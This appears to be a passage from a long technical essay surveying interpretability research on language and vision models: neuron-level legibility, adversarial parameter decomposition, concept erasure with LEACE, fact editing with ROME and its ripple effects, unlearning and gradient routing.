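InceptionV1's last layer was the hardest to interpret, with almost no neurons that were easy to understand. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. He trained a network with ordinary improvements developed after InceptionV1, keeping the model size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the newer network's design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, meaning each block adds to its input instead of replacing it.

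He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, so a single neuron might cover many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Superposition instead predicts that a network short of neurons will put unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. Neurons for continuous curves and closed loops in general replaced neurons that had detected curves at particular angles. But curves are common in photographs, and overlapping storage works best for concepts that rarely occur together, so superposition might not show up in this test.

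*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports the opposite view of neurons. It finds that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, neurons describe the activations less completely than principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and are harder to understand. AlexNet has no residual connections either, so this result fits Cammarata's explanation about as well as it fits superposition.

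### Counting jobs in language models

For language models the starting point was bleak. An automated project that Cammarata began at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the neuron poles as follows:

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
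|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The 1.7% and the 90% come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between them isn't a fifty-fold improvement. The 90% also depends on where the auditors set their thresholds. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A stricter cutoff would exclude these related subjects and leave only Trump. The auditors also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one concept.

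The tools can also miss something a neuron detects. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only earlier text. Cammarata regards the single score as a rough guide and cares more about why one neuron responds to different things.

高's answer is a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. He also gives a longer example from vision, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers branches out to yellow things, round things and creatures in flower fields,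 and eventually responds to broccoli.

Under superposition, a neuron responds to an arbitrary set of things that can share it because they don't interfere with each other, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because the neuron grew from one to the next. A plausible chain between them is weak evidence of such growth by itself, because a person can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. That is better evidence, because watching training can show whether a neuron responded to "diy" on the way to "do it yourself".

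Even a genuine chain makes it awkward to extract a single concept, because a person who wants "do it yourself" gets a neuron that also responds to a pair of letters.

### Testing the descriptions

A description of a neuron should predict how it responds to new inputs. DeepTech深科技 describes a test of this on 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which one AI agent explained what activates a neuron and a second agent, which saw only the explanation, wrote new texts to activate it. Where the explanation could be properly assessed, 76% of these texts activated the neuron strongly. The agents also wrote counterexamples that were close in meaning, and only 11% of those activated it strongly.

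*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper that Goodfire published in November, reports larger tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. The researchers turned off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each token, and the model's loss (how far off its predictions are) rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had either a single kind of role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

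Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The comparison passages were random text, so a vague description might have been enough. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values a model had guessed for each token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. So the descriptions capture most of what neurons do when strongly active, but still miss a good part of it.

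In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from the research lab Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a language model's computations using MLP neurons is about as sparse as using sparse autoencoders. This let them trace circuits, the chains of units behind a particular output, directly through the neurons.

It is less clear how much of this holds for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left untouched the expert that is active on every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active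 neurons rather than 8%. These figures are for preserving the whole prediction, and a single concept may need far fewer neurons. But they suggest that reading a large model one neuron at a time would be a huge job even if every neuron had a good label.

### What the critics dispute

The essay attracted enthusiastic praise and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three objections:

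- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier.
- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. He thought the essay would leave the public with unrealistic ideas about the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability.

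Potts's remark was fair to the essay on its own, which presented its claim as a hypothesis and gave preliminary figures for language models. It is less fair now that the companion paper has supplied measurements. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% because the two describe different things, just as a person could label every part in an engine and still not know how the engine works. Cammarata accepts part of this, saying that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

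### Readable but not detachable

If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, reading and steering a model would need no dictionary. There is some direct evidence for this. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

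Deleting a concept is harder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a companion post by Shone and Dunlap (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is easy to read, and across Shone and Dunlap's samples a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But switching this neuron off would weaken the model's recall of both facts. It probably wouldn't erase either, because they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

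Part of the difficulty is that neurons' output vectors inevitably overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 MLP neurons all add to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons even though directions in the stream still overlap.

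Copying a neuron into another model raises the coordinate problem again, since g, u and w refer to positions in one particular residual stream. This matters less within a single model, where Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. But that result applies only to w. The vectors g and u are useful only if earlier neurons have already written something for them to read. InceptionV1's front-facing neurons likewise depend on earlier layers that detect an object's shape and pose, and they matter only because the car and dog classifiers use their output. Anyone installing "facing the camera" in a network without it would also have to copy those earlier neurons and whatever they depend on, and it is not obvious where the copying could stop.

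## Splitting a small language model's weights into separate parts

Studying neurons leaves out a transformer's attention layers, which move information between token positions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for units in the weights instead, splitting all the attention and MLP weights of a small language model into simple pieces.

The argument for splitting the weights is that the model uses them to compute its activations. A direction in the activations can show that a model represents a princess as female, but not which weights produced that result or which ones someone would have to change to prevent it. A sparse autoencoder also has its own structure, so it may reproduce the activations in a way that has little to do with how the model computes them, whereas any selection of pieces from the weights is still a possible setting of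 the original network.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach, called parameter decomposition. A version that needs less compute followed the same year. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. The 2026 version is the first to decompose a whole language model.

### What a rank-one piece does

A weight matrix W turns an activation vector h into a new vector, Wh. Bushnaq and colleagues write W as a sum of rank-one matrices, the simplest kind that does anything. A rank-one matrix is made from a reading vector v and a writing vector u, and its entry in row i and column j is uᵢ × vⱼ. The usual notation is uvᵀ. Applied to h, it gives

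(uvᵀ)h = (v · h) u,

so it reads a single number from h and adds that much of u to the output.

Suppose the first entry of h stands for "elephant" and the second for "French". An elephant piece has v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), so its matrix has rows (0, 0) and (3, 0). A French piece has v = (0, 1) and u = (1, 1), so both of its rows are (0, 1). The two matrices add up to one with rows (0, 1) and (3, 1). If an English sentence about elephants gives h = (2, 0), the elephant piece outputs (0, 6) and the French piece outputs (0, 0). Deleting the French piece would therefore not change the output for this sentence, but it would for a French one.

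The full sum for each matrix is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the C pieces leave out. Including Δ makes the sum exact by definition, and training pushes it toward zero. There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

More than one set of pieces can add up to W. The matrix in the example can also be split into one piece per row, but then processing a French sentence requires both pieces instead of one. The method therefore searches for a split that requires few pieces on any given input.

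### Removal by an adversary

The researchers call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It works like this:

1. They give each matrix more pieces than it should need, with random starting vectors.
2. An extra network, trained alongside the pieces, takes in the model's activations and assigns every piece an importance g at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed).
3. They multiply each piece by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays whole, while a piece with g = 0 can be fully present, fully absent or anything in between.
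4. They run the model with these altered weights and penalize any difference from the original model's predictions. They do this both for random values of r and for values that an adversary, a separate optimizer, has adjusted to make the predictions as bad as possible.
5. They penalize high importances, so that training marks as few pieces as possible as needed.

A test that removed all the unneeded pieces together would be much easier to pass. Suppose the elephant example had two more pieces, one that outputs (10, 0) for the elephant sentence and one that outputs (−10, 0). Removing both doesn't change the total output, so the easier test would count both as unneeded, but an adversary would find that removing only one shifts the output by 10.

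A lookup table would also pass the easier test. Someone could create a separate piece for each training example, have it produce the right output, and label all the other pieces unneeded for that example. The result would match the model on every training example without showing how the model works. This fails when an adversary can switch the other pieces back on, because their combined output would overwhelm the right one.

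The penalty in step 5 also rises slightly faster than the frequency with which a piece is needed, so one piece needed on half of all tokens adds more to the penalty than two pieces needed on a quarter each. Without this difference, a single piece could end up with two unrelated functions, usually one for positive readings and one for negative readings, like the two poles of a neuron.

An adversary with no restrictions would make the test too strict. Suppose a sentence doesn't use 100 circuits in superposition, half of which add 0.1 to some output number while the other half subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel out. Removing only the 50 that subtract would raise the number by 5, although no single circuit matters. When Bushnaq and colleagues test a finished decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same r for a piece across a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find recurring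 faults instead of exploiting the noise in one sentence.

### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues allotted 38,912 parts to its 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 of those parts ended up in use. Processing a token required 205 of them on average.

They measured how well the model predicts new text with different selections of pieces, always without Δ. The last column shows what share of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

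| Weights in use | Loss (lower is better) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The low percentages partly reflect how slowly a language model improves late in training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Their own pieces replaced every layer, but in a far smaller model.

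In the bottom two rows of the table, removing the unneeded pieces completely is noticeably worse than leaving random amounts of them in place, so together they still contribute something.

The adversary does far more damage. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. It was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps to improve its choice, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues report that deleting all the weights gives about 67. The pieces are therefore separable under random removal and a brief search for bad combinations, but not under a long search.

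It isn't clear how much robustness anyone needs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by the removals people would want to make, such as erasing a model's knowledge of biology. Someone doing that would choose pieces for their content, rather than at random or to cause damage. The effect should therefore fall between the figures above, but they don't show where.

### Comparison with transcoders

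The paper compares its method mainly with transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few latents at a time, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. A per-layer transcoder replaces one block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also write to later layers.

Transcoders usually learn to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD's weight pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders trained this way, for the same number of active units. This held for all three ways they tried of counting the units. But VPD had an advantage because it trains on the model's final predictions, which the test measured. When the transcoders were trained on those predictions too, the best of them raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

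That success depended heavily on the set-up. The best transcoders were trained with the original model's activations as input to every layer. When they received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 3. The figure for VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all conditions. VPD, which is slightly worse but stable, is probably the better choice for finding out what the model itself does, because a transcoder that works with only one kind of input has learned to compensate for something.

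To compare how easy the units are to interpret, the researchers gave a language model a set of passages, all but one of which activated the same unit, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Weight pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on final predictions. The researchers ignored importances below 0.1 for this comparison, and the scores were much lower without that cutoff.

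VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to break one latent into several. The researchers ran it with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This range comes from a different counting method than the earlier figure of 10,000. In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

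A second check was less convincing. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest run. But pieces from different VPD runs don't resemble each other much, so few of them could have had two close matches.

The results from different random seeds show the same lack of resemblance. For each unit in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar unit in another run, and then averaged the cosine similarities:

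| Unit | Average similarity to best match |
|---|---|
| Weight piece, writing vector | 0.48 |
| Weight piece, reading vector | 0.52 |
| Weight piece, both together | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |

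The similarity for both vectors together is only 0.28 because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their reading vectors times that of their writing vectors. This is still well above the 0.01 for untrained pieces, but it is a poor result if the method is meant to find the model's true parts. Ordinary transcoders are much more consistent.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. Networks may learn well partly because many different settings of the weights work, and many decompositions may likewise be equally faithful to one model. They say that pieces with all the properties they train for would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

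### How the model predicts "her"

The model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word after "The princess lost". To find the pieces this prediction depends on, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and repeated the search for importances on this sentence alone. They then estimated how strongly each piece influences the others.

The researchers found two main pathways. One starts at "princess", where pieces in the first layer respond to women and female names, among other things. Attention in the last layer carries that information forward to "lost". Deleting a single piece of that layer's attention weights changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns that could follow such a verb.

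Six pieces are enough to form these pathways. With only those six active, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. It also produces "her" after "The lady lost". These results could suggest that the researchers had extracted the mechanism for "her".

But the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005 when the adversary can partly restore the other pieces in any combination. The researchers searched for a set that could withstand the adversary and found one with 150 pieces, though the probability still fell to 0.443. Many of the additional pieces seem to suppress computations that would lead to other words. The six pieces can produce the right answer alone, but in the working model they depend on many others to keep competing predictions down.

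"The prince lost" gave a similar result, with 160 pieces, 95 of them shared with the "princess" set at the same word positions. The pathway from "prince" was less specific to gender, though, and its pieces also responded in female contexts. When the researchers ran the "princess" sentence using only the six main pieces from the "prince" sentence, the model predicted "his". The model seems to default to "his" and switch when something indicates a woman. If so, it has pieces for "female" that someone could try to remove, but perhaps no matching pieces for "male".

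### Jobs that several attention heads share

An attention layer has several heads, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. Researchers have usually studied attention one head at a time, but in this model the pieces mostly span several heads. For example, many heads in the second layer attend to the most recent tokens, and deleting one piece greatly reduced this in all of them. A study of individual heads would have found several copies of the behaviour and no single component to remove to turn it off.

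A piece of an attention layer can also depend heavily on other pieces. One piece responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but the model's output usually depends on it only when "it" or "there" came earlier, because it works by matching other pieces that respond to those words. In a sentence beginning "she is", it responds to the verb just as strongly but usually has nothing to match, so removing it makes no difference. A probe would detect the verb in either case, although the model uses that information mainly after "it" or "there".

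### Rewriting the emoticons

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand to make it turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". This is difficult because emoticons begin with characters such as ":" and "=", which have many other uses, so changing what the model predicts after every colon would do a lot of damage.

They found six pieces in one MLP matrix of the third layer that respond to these characters when they begin an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere. They picked one, left its reading vector v alone and replaced its writing vector u:

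W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ.

Here ô is a vector of length one that raises the score of "o" in the model's output, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula subtracts ô because this piece's reading happens to be negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel. The edit required no training and made the model much more likely to complete emoticons with "o".

The researchers measured the side effects by comparing the edited model's other predictions with the original's. They did the same for a LoRA, a small trained change to the same matrix. The LoRA's training rewarded "o" after the first character of an emoticon and penalized changes to the predictions around it.

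| | Side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Side effects across all other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | smaller than the hand edit's | larger than the hand edit's |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | smaller than the hand edit's | smaller than the hand edit's |

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the edit "brain surgery" but says fine-tuning still performs better. The researchers also say they picked a favourable example, because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. Some of the side effects may come from the model's last layer, which receives the new vector before the output does. Choosing the vector more carefully might avoid this.

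The comparison is slightly unfair to the hand edit because the researchers used the decomposition to choose the LoRA's training examples, picking tokens where the emoticon piece was needed. Someone without the decomposition would have had to collect those examples another way. This suggests the method could be useful where labelled examples are scarce or where people want to know exactly what an edit changed.

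The edit changes what the model does with a concept but doesn't remove the concept. The model still detects emoticons using its earlier layers and the same reading vector. Copying the piece into another model would be difficult for the same reasons as copying a neuron.

### Grouping the pieces

Each piece belongs to a single matrix, but the model uses several matrices to get from "princess" to "her", so recovering a whole mechanism requires grouping pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues merge pieces that the model tends to need at the same time. They look for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which groups the model needs for each token, with a penalty for large groups. One resulting group contains pieces from the attention weights of two layers, and all of these pieces respond to opening angle brackets.

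The procedure compares only pieces that are needed at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, as they often do in attention. The researchers didn't tune it carefully and rarely used it, since most pieces made sense individually. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* describes a later experiment in which Mayner expected to get better groups by comparing how pieces affect the output. The simpler measure of which pieces are needed together did better.

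The method also has a limit that better grouping wouldn't remove. It distinguishes jobs by the inputs on which they are needed, so if a model always uses two concepts together, no removal test on ordinary text can tell them apart.

### Cost and larger models

The extra network that assigns the importances has about 540 million parameters, judging from its published dimensions, eight times as many as the language model it helps to take apart. Training used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as were used to train the language model, but each step involved several runs of the model to improve the adversary's choices. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it might take less compute to decompose a model for only one kind of text, which would be enough for someone interested in a single subject.

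VPD's developers expected the method to need further changes as models grow, and deeper models may require a more thorough adversary. By September 2026, the method had been tried on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes training VPD and several variants on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, which is more than a hundred times the size of the original test model. The training used 2 billion tokens and aimed for an average of 32 active pieces. Some of the variants drop the removal tests or the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights. Dropping either one may make training easier, but it also leaves less reason to believe that the pieces belong to the model.

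## Deleting one concept and checking what else changes

Deleting a concept can test whether it is a separate unit. If it is, the network's other abilities should remain intact. The emoticon edit could not test this because it left the concept in place.

If deleting a concept also damages other abilities, there are two possible explanations. The concept may share its storage with other concepts, or it may be stored separately but still be needed by those abilities, as a car needs its fuel pump to run.

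### Erasing a concept from the activations

The obvious way to delete a concept from the activations is to find its direction and set the activations' component along it to zero. A new probe can often still detect the concept, because other directions also correlate with it. One older method repeats this step many times. When researchers used it to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an early Google language model, probes still identified them better than chance after it had removed 360 directions.

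*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) needed only 17. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, guarantees that no linear probe can afterwards predict the concept with a lower loss than a probe that always gives the same answer. This holds for every convex loss, including the ones researchers normally use to train probes. The paper proves that the guarantee holds exactly when inputs with the concept and inputs without it have the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activation, so when those averages are equal, the probe's average output is the same for both groups.

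Many erasures meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by squared distance:

r(h) = h − A⁺PA(h − μ)

1. Subtract the average activation μ from h, then multiply by a matrix A that makes the activations vary equally in all directions, with no correlations between them.
2. Use the projection P to keep only the part that correlates with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept this is at most one direction.
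3. Undo the rescaling with A⁺ and subtract the result from h.

Suppose a model reads biographies of nurses and surgeons in equal numbers, and 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men. The first of its two activations is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The second is 1 for a nurse and 0 for a surgeon. Setting the first number to a constant would not hide gender, because guessing "woman" for every nurse would be right 80% of the time. LEACE gives this instead:

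| Biography | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| Man, nurse | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| Woman, surgeon | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| Man, surgeon | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) |

Women and men now both average (0.5, 0.5), so the guarantee holds. But a nonlinear reader can still identify everyone's gender, since only women have the values 0.7 and −0.3. A transformer's own layers are nonlinear, so the model might also be able to identify gender. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

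Even a linear probe can recover gender when applied only to nurses, where 0.7 means a woman and 1.3 a man. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee applies to the whole population, not to each group within it. The erasure also made the profession reading depend partly on gender. When two concepts are correlated, hiding one from linear probes also changes the other.

Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test on real biographies. They erased gender from BERT's activations, and a classifier's accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly classified women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The larger gap doesn't violate the guarantee, because the gap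 compares people within one profession.

Erasing part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A predictor that uses only how common each word is has a loss of 2.90.

A language model probably relies on part of speech for almost everything it writes, so deleting that concept should raise the loss even if nothing else is removed. But the size of the increase also depends on the method. An older technique that ignores correlations between activations raised the loss to 3.24 while erasing the same concept. Much of that increase was therefore unnecessary, and nobody knows how much of LEACE's smaller increase was too.

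### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Editing a fact replaces knowledge instead of deleting it, but it also tests whether one piece of knowledge can be changed without disturbing the rest, and it is clearer which other answers should change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They scrambled the model's input for a subject's name, then restored one internal activation at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. The most important activations were those of the middle-layer MLP blocks at the last token of the name.

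Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of one such block as a lookup table. The activations for "Space Needle" are a key k, and the output Wk carries facts about the building. To move it from Seattle to Paris, ROME does the following:

1. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after various random openings and averages the activations to get k.
2. It searches for an output v that makes the model say the building is in Paris. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the building stays a building.
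3. It changes the matrix so that k now produces v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C measures how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that other text uses heavily. The added term is a rank-one matrix, like the pieces in the previous section.

The formula also gives the edit's side effects. For another subject with key q, the output shifts by (v − Wk) multiplied by (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). This ratio is 1 for the Space Needle. If it is 0.2 for another Seattle landmark, that landmark's output shifts a fifth as far toward Paris. The edit is therefore more precise when the model's keys are more distinct.

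By the usual tests, learned concepts are fairly distinct. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the correct answer was the more probable one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%.

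But the edit works in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested such consequences systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), using a benchmark called RippleEdits. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer correctly beforehand. The examples below come from one edit, which gives the musician Prince a new sibling, but the scores are averages over many edits made with ROME on GPT-2.

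| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the edited subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

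The first three rows show that the model doesn't use a single stored copy of a fact every time the fact is relevant. The last row is stronger evidence against separability, because the edit spoiled most of the answers it should have left unchanged. The standard tests had missed this because their questions were about other subjects.

Results varied with the model and the fact. Averaged over all the tests, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%. In every setting, edited models correctly answered at least 86.8% of questions that used another name for the same subject. Scores on logical consequences were much lower for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. In GPT-J, another language model, ROME scored 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts to update. Two years later, *ChainEdit* (2025) still described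 logical consequences as the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

When an edited model failed, it usually gave no answer or produced something wrong or unrelated, rather than giving its old answer. In a sample of 200 failures by GPT-2 after ROME edits, the old answer appeared in only 27%.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. This scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. The model could work out many of the consequences when it read the fact, so it had the necessary reasoning ability, but ROME had changed an answer without making the new fact available to that reasoning.

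### Many edits, and whole subjects

Repeated edits can do far more damage, though this depends on the method. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model. After 100 edits with either of two existing methods, accuracy was close to zero on three basic language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy fell that low by 500 edits with a third method, but stayed near its original level with the paper's own method.

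Older methods can also avoid collapse. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a version of MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, on two models that write by filling in masked words. Average scores on six general benchmarks stayed within 0.5 points of the original for one model and 1.8 points for the other.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) shows that editing can damage a model without changing its test scores. Anand made 1,000 edits to the same Qwen model by training a small add-on to its weights. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was unchanged to four decimal places. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted unedited facts and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the passage's. The strength of this preference normally varies a lot from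 fact to fact, but the spread was 36% smaller after the edits, which means the model had become less discriminating about which passages to believe.

MEMIT did similar harm to how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and it lowered the MMLU score from 0.6275 to 0.6050. Random changes to the weights did slightly less of this harm, even though they cut the score to 0.3725. General weakening of the model therefore doesn't explain the effect.

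Other researchers try to remove an entire subject from a finished model by training it to do badly on that subject, which they call unlearning. *RippleBench* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on hazardous biology, with questions at increasing distances from the target. All eight removed too much, lowering accuracy even on topics far from the target, and too little, since the closest topics lost much less accuracy than the target questions themselves. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, likewise found that the damage shrinks with distance in meaning but crosses subject boundaries.

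Knowledge that seems deleted can often be restored, so a low score after unlearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

Adding separate storage for new facts, instead of rewriting existing weights, may avoid these problems. In the medical tests of *MedKIT* (2026), methods that add storage left related facts mostly unchanged, while MEMIT and another method that rewrites existing weights strongly disturbed them.

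### Giving a concept its own place during training

Training adjusts each weight in a network according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these gradients depending on the text, so that text about a chosen subject can update only a chosen part of the network, although the whole network still processes it.

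In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and reserved one coordinate of the residual stream in its middle layers. Whenever the next word was "California", gradients could flow back through those layers only along that coordinate. After training, adding to its value made the model write about California. The researchers therefore knew in advance which coordinate would hold the concept, which nobody knows for an ordinary network.

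However, the reserved number was not specific to California. The words most closely aligned with it also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which Cloud and colleagues had never routed there. They call this absorption. Once part of the network becomes useful for a subject, the network starts to use it for related text too, and as a result is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption helps if someone wants to remove a broad subject and has labelled only some of the text, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to isolate exactly one concept.

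Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words to certain neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, then deleted the neurons. The damage was not limited to virology at first, as the loss rose by 1.7 on virology text and by 1.9 on ordinary text. After some further training, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above on ordinary text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and set aside a small part of every layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training followed three rules:

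- Biology articles update only the biology part.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the biology part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- The remaining articles update everything as usual.

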